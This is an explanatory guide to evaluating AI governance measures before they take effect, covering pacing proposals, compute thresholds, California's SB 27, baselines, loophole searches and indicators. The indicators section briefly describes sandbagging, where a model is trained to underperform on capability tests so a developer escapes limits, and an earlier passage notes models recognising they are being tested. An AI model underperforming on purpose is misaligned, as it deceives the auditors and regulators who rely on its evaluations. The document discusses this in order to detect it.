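# How to evaluate AI governance measures before they take effect

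## What advance evaluation is and what it has to answer

Advance evaluation, which officials also call ex ante evaluation, is the assessment of a governance measure before it takes effect. A governance measure is a law, rule, standard, international agreement or formal company commitment meant to change how people build or use AI. Evaluators have no results to examine yet, so they work from reasoning, estimates, models and rehearsals.

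On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that build them. One principle is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a new and markedly stronger model to help make later models more capable. A day later, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose forecasting model suggested that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate a 126-day delay to a later milestone, superintelligence.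 Advance evaluation has to assess whether these estimates are credible and whether a delay of that size is worth the measure's drawbacks.

### Neighbouring kinds of assessment

In AI, "evaluation" usually means a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do that developers typically run before release. A tester might give a model a hundred programming tasks and count how many it finishes. Legislators can build such a score into a rule, for instance by starting the waiting period only for models that beat their predecessors by some margin. But the score is evidence only about the model, so it doesn't show whether the waiting period would slow anything down.

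Monitoring starts once a rule is in force. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that advises governments on regulation, treats assessing proposals and later evaluating regulations as separate activities. A regulator monitoring a waiting period would compare the date a company finished training a model with the date its staff first used it for research. An advance evaluator has no such records, but the advance evaluation is a good time to decide which records companies will have to keep.

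Predicting whether a bill will pass is also different from evaluating it, because its chance of passing doesn't determine how useful it would be. A bill with a 5% chance of passing may be excellent. Political forecasts still matter to the evaluation, because a proposal adds less if a similar law will probably pass anyway.

A bill's subject also doesn't show what effect the bill will have. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly a bill's text emphasises each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The scores help legislators who face hundreds of bills, but the researchers state that they do not assess effectiveness. A bill can score high on safety without making anyone safer.

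### How rules pick out the models they cover

Many AI rules apply only above a threshold, and the commonest threshold is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A rule of thumb for language models multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about

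6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This model falls just short, but training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and exceed the threshold.

Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it tracks capability only loosely, since better methods let developers get the same performance from less compute. Capability evaluations are closer to what legislators worry about, but they happen later, and the results can be misleading if a model recognizes that it is being tested. "Frontier model" is weak as a legal category because the frontier moves, so a fixed threshold that covers only the leading models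 this year may cover dozens of ordinary ones later.

### Four questions about any measure

An evaluator has to find out whether the measure will act on the cause of the harm, how large its effect will be, what it will cost and who will bear that cost, and how the people and companies affected will respond.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on Impact Assessment* require officials to explain how a problem is linked to its underlying drivers, and how those drivers are linked to the objectives and policy options. This exercise can reveal that a measure addresses the right cause but has only a weak effect on it. Amodei, for example, describes the danger of a chain of AI models that build their own successors without human understanding. Its cause is a loop in which each new model speeds up work on the next. A waiting period acts on that loop only weakly because it holds back just the newest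 model. Researchers continue working with the best model already in use, which, as Gould and Bostock point out, is only slightly behind.

An example from outside AI shows how an evaluator can get the cause wrong. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes an analysis of why engineering students drop out. First-semester grades strongly predicted dropout but gave the university little to act on, because they mostly reflected how well prepared students were on arrival. A university rule that set a threshold for "regular" status had its own effects, beyond what students' performance would explain. A university that targeted only its best predictor would have misspent its money and left the harmful rule in place.

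Evaluators can only judge the size of a measure's effect against a baseline, which is what they expect to happen if nobody adopts the measure. If a developer already tests each new model for 30 days before its researchers may use it, a 60-day rule adds 30 days. For a company that already waits 14 days, the same rule adds 46. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait and had also pushed the start of its next training run from November to January. An evaluator who only compared the months before a law with the months after it would attribute to the law delays that the company had chosen itself.

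An evaluation also has to compare a measure's effect with a goal. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of about four months is a real gain, but it is much shorter than the one Amodei described.

An evaluation has to estimate a measure's total costs and who would bear them. The OECD tells governments always to try to assess all potential costs and benefits, including indirect ones. A waiting period slows developers' research, delays whatever the next model would have brought patients and customers, and lets rivals outside the law's reach gain ground. That last effect can limit what the measure achieves. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that domestic rules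 alone probably cannot do it. Costs also fall unevenly within a country. Paz argues that uniform duties suit large companies, which can absorb them, and push out start-ups and university groups.

Evaluators also have to consider how companies will respond to a measure, because the response can invalidate their other conclusions. Amodei's wording covers a model "with significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release many small improvements, none significant on its own, and never trigger the waiting period. Lifland's two-month estimate assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The estimate therefore leaves out the most obvious way around the rule. A legislator who reads only the headline number will not know this, though the omission is not a fault in the model.

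### Where the practice comes from

Most of the official procedure for advance evaluation comes from regulatory impact assessment. In 1974 President Ford ordered American agencies to prepare inflation impact statements for their proposed regulations, and in 1981 President Reagan barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. Other governments adopted the practice over the following decades. The OECD now describes impact assessment as a way to help officials find the most efficient and effective option, including not regulating, before they decide. Officials consult the people affected, define the problem, state the objective and compare alternatives. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) adds that they should quantify significant impacts where they can.

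Calculating numbers of that kind requires some agreement about how the world works. Policy analysis under deep uncertainty was developed for cases where experts agree on neither the mechanism nor the odds, such as long-range water planning and climate policy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed much of it. Analysts test each option against a large number of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails, instead of calculating the best choice for the most likely future. Suppose measure A scores 9, 9 and 1 out of 10 in three futures, and measure B scores 6, 6 and 5. A has the higher average (6.3 against 5.7) and does better in two of the three futures. But if any score under 4 is a disaster, and nobody can say how likely the third future is, there is a good case for B. Analysts call B a robust measure because it does acceptably across many plausible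 futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

Advance evaluation took from wargaming the use of a live opponent. Prussian officers in the 1820s trained on a map game in which two sides gave orders and an umpire ruled on the outcome. In the tabletop exercise, its civilian descendant, people play governments, companies or other actors and respond to events as they unfold. A player whose job is to get round a rule may find a reaction that the builder of a spreadsheet model did not think to include.

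### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments need advance evaluation because waiting to see a technology's harms makes the technology harder to control, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980. While a technology is young, society could still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the harms are hard to know early because a new technology is still changing shape, and its effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and build institutions around it.

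The waiting period is an unusually clear case of a rule that needs advance evaluation. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its own successors unaided but may be able to soon. Nobody has observed the harm that the rule would prevent, and if Amodei is right about the danger, waiting to observe it would be unwise.

*The Science Fiction Science Method (2025)* describes two ways out of the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can keep rules flexible enough to change as people learn about the technology, or researchers can try to work out early which futures would follow from different rules, and from having none. Advance evaluation is the second approach, and it works better when combined with flexible rules. Collingridge himself leaned towards flexibility. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open,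 choosing technologies that tolerate error, and preventing any one system from becoming too entrenched to change. Drawing on Collingridge, they also argue that knowing about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when little is known about the technology itself.

By these standards, a waiting period has an advantage whatever its exact effect, because an agency can change a number of days far more easily than it can dismantle an industry. Amodei's version lets an agency lengthen the period substantially.

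### The argument for simulating rules first

Hugo Roger Paz, an engineering academic at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, argued in two December 2025 papers that the usual way of preparing AI rules neglects how those being regulated will respond. Paz regards the AI industry as a complex adaptive system, whose members keep adjusting to each other and to the rules, so a rule's effect may be much larger or smaller than its size suggests.

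*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) illustrates this with a regulator who wants to prevent discrimination in hiring and lending. The regulator classes the software as high-risk and demands bias audits, documentation and human oversight. A company then replaces its single system with a pre-filter, a recommender, a human reviewer and a later check, each of which falls below the high-risk threshold. Compliance is excellent on paper, but auditors look at the parts separately, while the discrimination arises from how they work together. The human reviewer, for example, relies on signals that the earlier stages have already shaped. Small firms that cannot afford such an arrangement leave the market.

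*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* applies the point to the EU AI Act. Paz says the EU consulted, carried out an impact assessment and did legal analysis, but never used computer simulation to explore how companies might restructure to escape the high-risk class or where they might move their development work. Paz proposes agent-based modelling, in which many simulated actors each follow their own decision rules and the analyst observes what they produce together. In the study of engineering students, such a model showed that some combinations of reforms lengthened the time to a degree without reducing dropout, an effect missed by analysis that held behaviour constant.

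The criticism of the Act's preparation seems fair, but there is little evidence that simulation would have done better. That evidence comes from engineering programmes at one university, as Paz acknowledges, and nobody has built the proposed system for AI rules. The hiring example is invented, and Paz worked out the splitting trick without any simulation. A model could add an estimate of how many companies would split their systems. If compliance costs a firm €400,000 a year and splitting its system costs €250,000, the firm will be tempted to split; if compliance costs €150,000, it will probably comply. A regulator would need real figures for different sorts of firm, and Paz concedes that the data to fill in such a model do not yet exist. Paz advises treating simulation results as hypotheses to test.

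### The methods and their price in time

The number of possible measures is a reason to begin with cheap methods. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) starts from 31 possible actions against AI-driven political manipulation, which can be combined in just over two billion ways. It recommends comparing options early, before paying for something like a randomised trial. In its screening method, a language model rates how serious a harm would seem with and without a set of actions. The paper states that this measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction.

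The times below are rough, though two have a firmer basis. The European Commission's guidelines, as of 2017, set 12 weeks for public consultation. The two estimates of the waiting period's effect appeared within two days of the proposal because the model already existed.

| Method | What it can show | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Which option is worth its cost, and who pays | Months, including 12 weeks of consultation at the Commission |
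| Written scenario: a concrete, dated account of one way events could go | Gaps in a draft and conditions under which it fails | Days to weeks |
| Tabletop exercise | Responses that the drafters did not think of | About a day to play, weeks or months to prepare |
| Computer model | Size of an effect under stated assumptions, and which assumptions drive it | Days with an existing model, months to build one |
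| Simulation with language models | A first ranking of many options by how people might judge them | Days to weeks, longer with checks against human answers |
| Pilot or regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial) | What a few real participants do | Months to years |
| Introduction in stages | Real effects, while the rule is still easy to change | Years |

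## Stating the proposal so that it can be tested

An evaluator can test a proposal once it is clear who must do what, from which date, who will enforce it, how the duty should reduce the harm, and what would happen without it. Public calls for action rarely include all of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve AI models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. That could mean a delay of a week or ten years, by one company or all of them.

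### Splitting "pacing" into mechanisms

"Pacing" is the usual name for this goal. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. Four months later, the newsletter essay *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argued that nobody knew what the word meant, so opponents could attack supporters for plans they did not have, and supporters could promise benefits that no real mechanism would deliver. Leicht distinguishes input limits, which reduce the resources going into development; safety gates, which hold up development until a model meets a standard; and speed limits, which cap how much progress is allowed at a time.

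AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of AI capability. It proposes four mechanisms and gives trial values.

| Mechanism | Example value | Who checks | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | All computing power goes to serving customers | Several options, since the rule is simple | Companies stockpile training data for later |
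| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | Auditors with access inside the company | An outside firm generates training data with the model and sends it back |
| Minimum age for models used in AI research | Nine months since training | Auditors who inspect what staff use models for | Staff describe ordinary research as exempt safety work |
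| Ceiling on risk | 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction | Independent risk assessors | Companies put pressure on the assessors |

An evaluator who scored "pacing" as a whole would miss the differences between these mechanisms. According to the AI Futures Project, minimum shares add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. A minimum age, or waiting period, slows progress more at the higher levels, where the group thinks extra time is most valuable. The risk ceiling limits the danger directly, but it works only if assessors can estimate that danger, and the group expects it to be hard to run competently.

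### What SB 27 would require

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would turn two of these ideas into legal duties. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out its terms. It covers any company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. From 1 April 2027, such a company would face a research compute cap, which limits the share of its computing power it may use to make AI more capable.

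The company would also face a waiting period, starting from the last change to the weights (the adjustable numbers) of any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. During the wait, it could continue training and testing the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Only the state's Attorney General could enforce these duties, through court orders and fines.

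That settles most of what an evaluator needs to know, but the drafters left the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. Until they fill these in, an evaluator can only estimate what SB 27 would do at particular values. A cap of 90% might change nothing, while a cap of 5% would stop most research. The evaluator can pick a few values and, for each, write a prediction that the companies' reports could prove wrong, such as "under a 40% cap, every covered company will report a research share of 40% or less for July 2027, against about 60% without the law".

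Each duty in the proposal needs its own start date. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that companies would have to publish monthly accounts of their models and computing power, and that independent evaluators would verify them. Lifland and colleagues point out that the verification starts only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator has no power to audit until then. During those 18 months, enforcement would rest largely on figures that the companies compile themselves.

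### Causal steps and hidden assumptions

A research compute cap is supposed to reduce the share of a company's computing power that goes to research. Researchers would then have less computing power to work with, so capabilities would improve more slowly, and people would use the extra time to make AI safer. Writing out these steps shows where the proposal could fail.

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for research. Capping research at 15% of the total would cut that to 15 units. But if the company's total grows to 400 units within a year, 15% of it is 60 units, and research is back at its old scale. The cap still has an effect, because without it the company would be using 240 units for research, but it no longer delivers the reduction a legislator may have expected.

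The last step in the chain can also fail, because a cap does not make anyone spend the extra time on safety. SB 27 partly addresses this by letting the state's emergency services office set a minimum share of computing power for safety from July 2027.

Drafters leave some steps out of a rule's text because they take them for granted. The US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. It would have controlled exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of closed frontier models worldwide. Eighteen countries would have had unrestricted access, China and other countries under arms embargoes would have faced an effective ban, and everyone else would have bought chips under caps and conditions.

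Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written before the withdrawal, identified five assumptions behind the framework and the wider American strategy:

- Chip controls would hold back China's own chip production.
- Chinese AI competition would stay mostly inside China.
- The United States could make other countries dependent on its technology and set conditions on their access.
- American developers could protect their huge investments from rivals who copied their work.
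- Energy demand would grow exponentially along with demand for AI.

For each assumption, the analysts listed what supported it, what worked against it and what to watch. The assumption about Chinese chip production already looked doubtful. Chinese manufacturers could still make advanced chips with older machines, which Dutch and Japanese suppliers could still service. Press reports suggested that the manufacturer SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on one AI production line from 20% to 40% in a year. A week after the framework appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to a leading American one at a fraction of the cost. Rhodium Group did not think this refuted the case for controls, because developers with more chips can use the same efficient methods to build better models.

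A list like this makes it possible to check roughly how confident to be in a measure. If a measure needs five independent assumptions to hold, and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five hold is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. But the framework's assumptions were not independent. Chinese companies would have few AI chips to sell abroad only if Chinese production stayed low, so if the assumption about production failed, the one about exports could easily fail too. When assumptions are linked like this, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product of their individual chances. The framework also didn't need all of its assumptions to hold, since export controls could work whatever happened to energy demand.

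### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can change the size of a measure's effect and even its direction. Suppose a company puts 60% of its computing power into frontier research, and SB 27 passes with a 40% cap.

| Baseline | Research share without SB 27 | Effect of a 40% cap |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60% | 20 points lower |
| Current law, which requires only reports and safety plans | 60% | 20 points lower |
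| Voluntary practice: the company has promised to go down to 45% | 45% | 5 points lower |
| Rival proposal: a moratorium that leaves 10% for permitted research | 10% | 30 points higher |

Current law makes no difference to the cap in this example, but it matters for the bill's monthly reports. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. An evaluator who compared SB 27 with no rule would credit the bill with transparency that those laws already require.

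Voluntary practice is an awkward baseline because a company can abandon it. If the imaginary company has a 70% chance of keeping its promise and otherwise stays at 60%, its expected share without the law is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 60 = 49.5%, and the cap's expected effect is 9.5 points. If a company makes a promise because it expects a law, counting that promise as part of the baseline understates the law's effect.

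Comparing a measure with a rival proposal helps a legislator choose between them, but it doesn't show what either would change. SB 27 arrived on the same day as several other California bills, including SB 11, which would impose what Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, calls an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium in the package as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI. Compared with a moratorium, SB 27's 40% cap is permissive. Lifland, who would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, can consistently favor SB 27 over the present situation and still think it too weak.

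Baselines can also change after a law passes. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it. If it became law on 1 October 2027 and covered SB 27, the California cap would lose its force after six months. Since nobody knows whether that will happen, an evaluator should estimate SB 27's effect both with and without the federal law.

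### Counting whom the rule will catch

A scope test counts the companies, models or systems that a rule will cover on its first day and some years later. The test is fairly easy to run when the rule sets a threshold in training compute. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act, and two had passed 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in the Diffusion Framework. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028.

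They start from the total computing power available for AI. One estimate is that it grows 3.4-fold a year, and another is 6.3-fold. They weight the lower estimate three times as heavily, which gives (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4, or about 4.1-fold. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

Then they divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when the largest models took most of it. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90%, or 1.22 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If those models averaged 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each, there would be about six of them. The program fills each size band with models until the compute runs out, and repeats this many times with different assumptions. An important assumption is the largest model's share of the year's training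 compute, which they vary from 5% to 50%. At most two companies could train a model that big if its share were 50%, and at most twenty if it were 5%.

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, starts from the largest training run instead. It projects the size of that run from investment, the price-performance of chips and the length of training. It then uses the historical spread of model sizes, the number of models near the frontier and the total number of notable models each year to estimate how many will pass a threshold.

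| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10<sup>25</sup> | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10<sup>26</sup> | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10<sup>26</sup> | Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the bounds of a 90% confidence interval, while Epoch AI's come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario, which differ almost ninefold by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment in the largest cluster of chips levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the frontier. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster reaches $1 trillion and there are 56 such models. Epoch AI's range therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about investment and competition,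 and better data on chips would do little to narrow it.

The two forecasts agree reasonably well. Epoch AI's median roughly doubles each year, which implies about 120 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the end of 2028. That is about 50% more than Kumar and Manning's median but within their range.

Neither forecast counts exactly the models a law would cover. Epoch AI includes only notable models and counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A regulator might count them separately. Kumar and Manning warn that their figures include models released only in China, which European law would not cover, and exclude companies that may take on legal duties by modifying someone else's model.

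Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* identifies 33 publicly disclosed models, many of them through estimates, since developers often don't publish their training compute. It describes Veo 2, a video generator that Google announced in December 2024, as recent, so the count probably dates from 2025. It therefore confirms the forecasts' starting point but doesn't test their later predictions. A new count could test those predictions. If the number of models grows by a steady percentage from 30 in April 2025 into Kumar and Manning's range for 2028, a count at the end of 2026 should find between about 53 and 86 models, with 65 matching their median.

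These ranges affect how many staff the regulator needs. An agency that assigned two reviewers to each covered model would have needed 60 reviewers in April 2025 and would need between 206 and 612 at the end of 2028. A threshold that moves with the frontier avoids this growth. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule applied, because that would depend on what its rivals had built.

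### Trying the categories on real systems

When a rule defines its scope in words, evaluators can try to classify a sample of real products under it. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, did this in *AI Act* (2023), while the EU AI Act was still being negotiated. Its researchers applied the draft rules of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council to more than 100 AI systems that companies use in their ordinary operations. They classed 18% as high-risk, the class with the heaviest duties for permitted systems, and 42% as low-risk. They could not tell whether the remaining 40% were high-risk.

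The true high-risk share in the sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%. Even with an agreed cost per system, any estimate of the Act's total cost would have been uncertain by a factor of three. appliedAI also traced unclear cases to the wording on critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, among other areas, which showed the drafters which wording to clarify.

The final Act differs from those drafts. The *Risk Classification Database* from appliedAI Institute for Europe notes that the 2023 work did not consider the filter in Article 6(3), which exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk. A later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the Act to 628 German start-ups and could not classify 69 of them. Of the other 559, it classed 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 (26.3%) as subject to transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) as low-risk.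 Depending on where the 69 belong, the high-risk share of the whole sample is between 23% and 34%, a much narrower range than in 2023.

The final wording is not the only explanation for that. The appliedAI Institute for Europe classified only each start-up's riskiest use of AI, which raises the high-risk share, and it combined lawyers' judgement with a language model and manual checks. The high-risk boundary was also still unsettled more than three years after the first trial. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) reports that the Commission was collecting comments on its guidance in June 2026.

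### Searching for loopholes

An evaluator searches for loopholes by reading a draft as a company's lawyer would, looking for the easiest way to comply without changing much. Lifland and colleagues did this for SB 27 within two days of its introduction. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so they looked for ways it might be too weak.

Their main worry is the exemption for models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or less. A company could do its research with a smaller model, which the waiting period does not cover, and perhaps escape the compute cap in the same way. They think training methods already improve so fast that a new model under the threshold can probably beat the older, larger models that a waiting period of several months would still allow. An evaluator can calculate how much more efficient the new methods would have to be. A new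 model just under the threshold would need methods about ten times as efficient to match an older model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but only twice as efficient to match one trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would not bring small companies under the rules, because the $1 billion spending test would still apply.

The spending test also has a gap, because only research on models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. If a company spent $3 billion on research, $2.2 billion of it on smaller models, only $0.8 billion would count and the company would fall outside the law. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the bill targets five companies, but that number could shrink if some of them shifted enough of their research to smaller models.

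Companies covered by the law would have other options. Each could choose the method of measuring its computing operations that makes its research share look smallest. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the findings might reach the developer. The fines might also be too low to matter. The maximum is $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, and the drafters left the percentage blank too. If they set it very low, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could break one rule all year for at most $365 million, or 0.7% of its revenue.

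A measure can also fail because it starts too late. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, and one of them thinks the most likely time is as early as May. If they are right, a law that takes effect in April might have only weeks to work before the event it is meant to delay.

Sceptics of the bill would look for different faults. Mowshowitz, who endorses it, mentions that the pseudonymous commentator Roon likes other provisions but worries about capping a fraction of computing power. A sceptic might also notice that the waiting period runs from the last change to a model's weights. A company that retrained a model to correct a dangerous fault would have to restart the waiting period, so it might delay the correction.

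## Choosing what to measure

Once a proposal is precise enough to test, an evaluator has to decide which numbers would show whether it works. The evaluator should choose them before the measure takes effect, because nobody can later collect a baseline that companies never recorded. Choosing early also stops supporters and opponents from picking whichever figures suit them afterwards.

### From inputs to harm

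An evaluator needs indicators for each step between a research compute cap and the harm it should reduce, and for side effects.

Inputs include training compute, staff and money. They can change within weeks, and developers hold the best data on them. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) points out that companies know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish it right away. Spending is less informative. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending includes computing power for customers, so it could keep rising even if a cap on training compute was working. Staff numbers can also mislead, because a company can hold them down by hiring contractors or giving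 the work to AI agents.

Compliance indicators show whether companies do what the rule requires, such as filing reports on time. They change by the first deadline, but most of the data comes from the companies themselves. Compliance can also look perfect because companies have decided that the rule doesn't apply to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier New York rule on AI as a warning about letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them.

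Capability indicators describe what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one number. Another indicator is task length. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, its score is eight hours. Both indicators change over months, as developers finish new models. Outsiders can test released models but need the developer's permission to test models kept for internal use. A developer hoping to avoid tighter limits might train a model to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks and by searching the company's work for signs of sandbagging. It also recommends including some private benchmarks, which are harder to game.

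Harm indicators count incidents and losses. They are closest to what legislators care about, but they are the last to change, and the data is scattered among developers, users and victims. Bommasani and colleagues found some evidence that people often fail to report incidents, such as bad reactions to vaccines, even when the law requires it. Suppose real AI incidents fall from 200 to 150 a year after a law passes, while the share that people report rises from 20% to 40%. The official count rises from 40 to 60, so the law appears to have made things worse. The California report recommends starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

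Side effects include market concentration, relocation and delayed benefits. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. If five companies have 20% each, the score is 5 × 20<sup>2</sup> = 2,000. If one leaves and the other four divide its customers equally, the score rises to 4 × 25<sup>2</sup> = 2,500. Changes in concentration usually take years to appear, and the score depends on how the analyst defines the market.

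Relocation could happen sooner. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that people can use computing power remotely, so data centres can move to places with looser rules. Data centre owners hold the relevant records, and a company can blame a law it opposes for a move it had already planned. Delayed benefits are harder to observe, because no record lists the patients who would have received a treatment sooner. An evaluator has to estimate these benefits against the baseline.

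Inputs are usually leading indicators, which change before the outcome the evaluator cares about, while incident counts are lagging indicators, which change only after that outcome has begun. Lagging indicators are often more convincing, but they come too late to help prevent an irreversible catastrophe. To prevent one, an evaluator has to rely on leading indicators, even though their connection to the outcome is less certain.

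### Whether a number tracks the thing it stands for

Construct validity is how well a number tracks what people use it to represent. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed indicators of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

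Anthropic produced that figure by drawing about 15,000 model development tasks from its July records and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. This is much better than asking staff for their impressions, but one Claude model is grading the contribution of others, and any blind spot they share would affect the result. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74).

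The 6% estimate in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) covers one week, 13 to 20 July. As IT之家 reports, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety. For example, a team of fifty people reading model transcripts might barely increase it.

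An indicator can also lose its validity once people have a reason to change it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in British monetary policy. Suppose a law required companies to use 25% of their research compute for safety. A company at 6% could report 25% by doing more safety research, running the same experiments on a wastefully large scale, or relabelling other projects.

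### Training compute as a proxy for risk

Legislators can't measure a model's danger directly, so they often use training compute as a proxy. Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons for this choice. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Outsiders can verify the amount of compute after training. Training at the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. And a developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold usually ends up with a weaker model.

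But a threshold based on training compute misses some dangerous models. A specialised biology model may need little compute and still help someone design a pathogen. Developers can also greatly improve a model after its main training run with comparatively little extra compute. A fixed threshold also covers fewer capable models as training methods improve. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a capability that once took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take only 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later. Bommasani and colleagues add that training compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and that developers increasingly get better results by having models do more computation when they answer.

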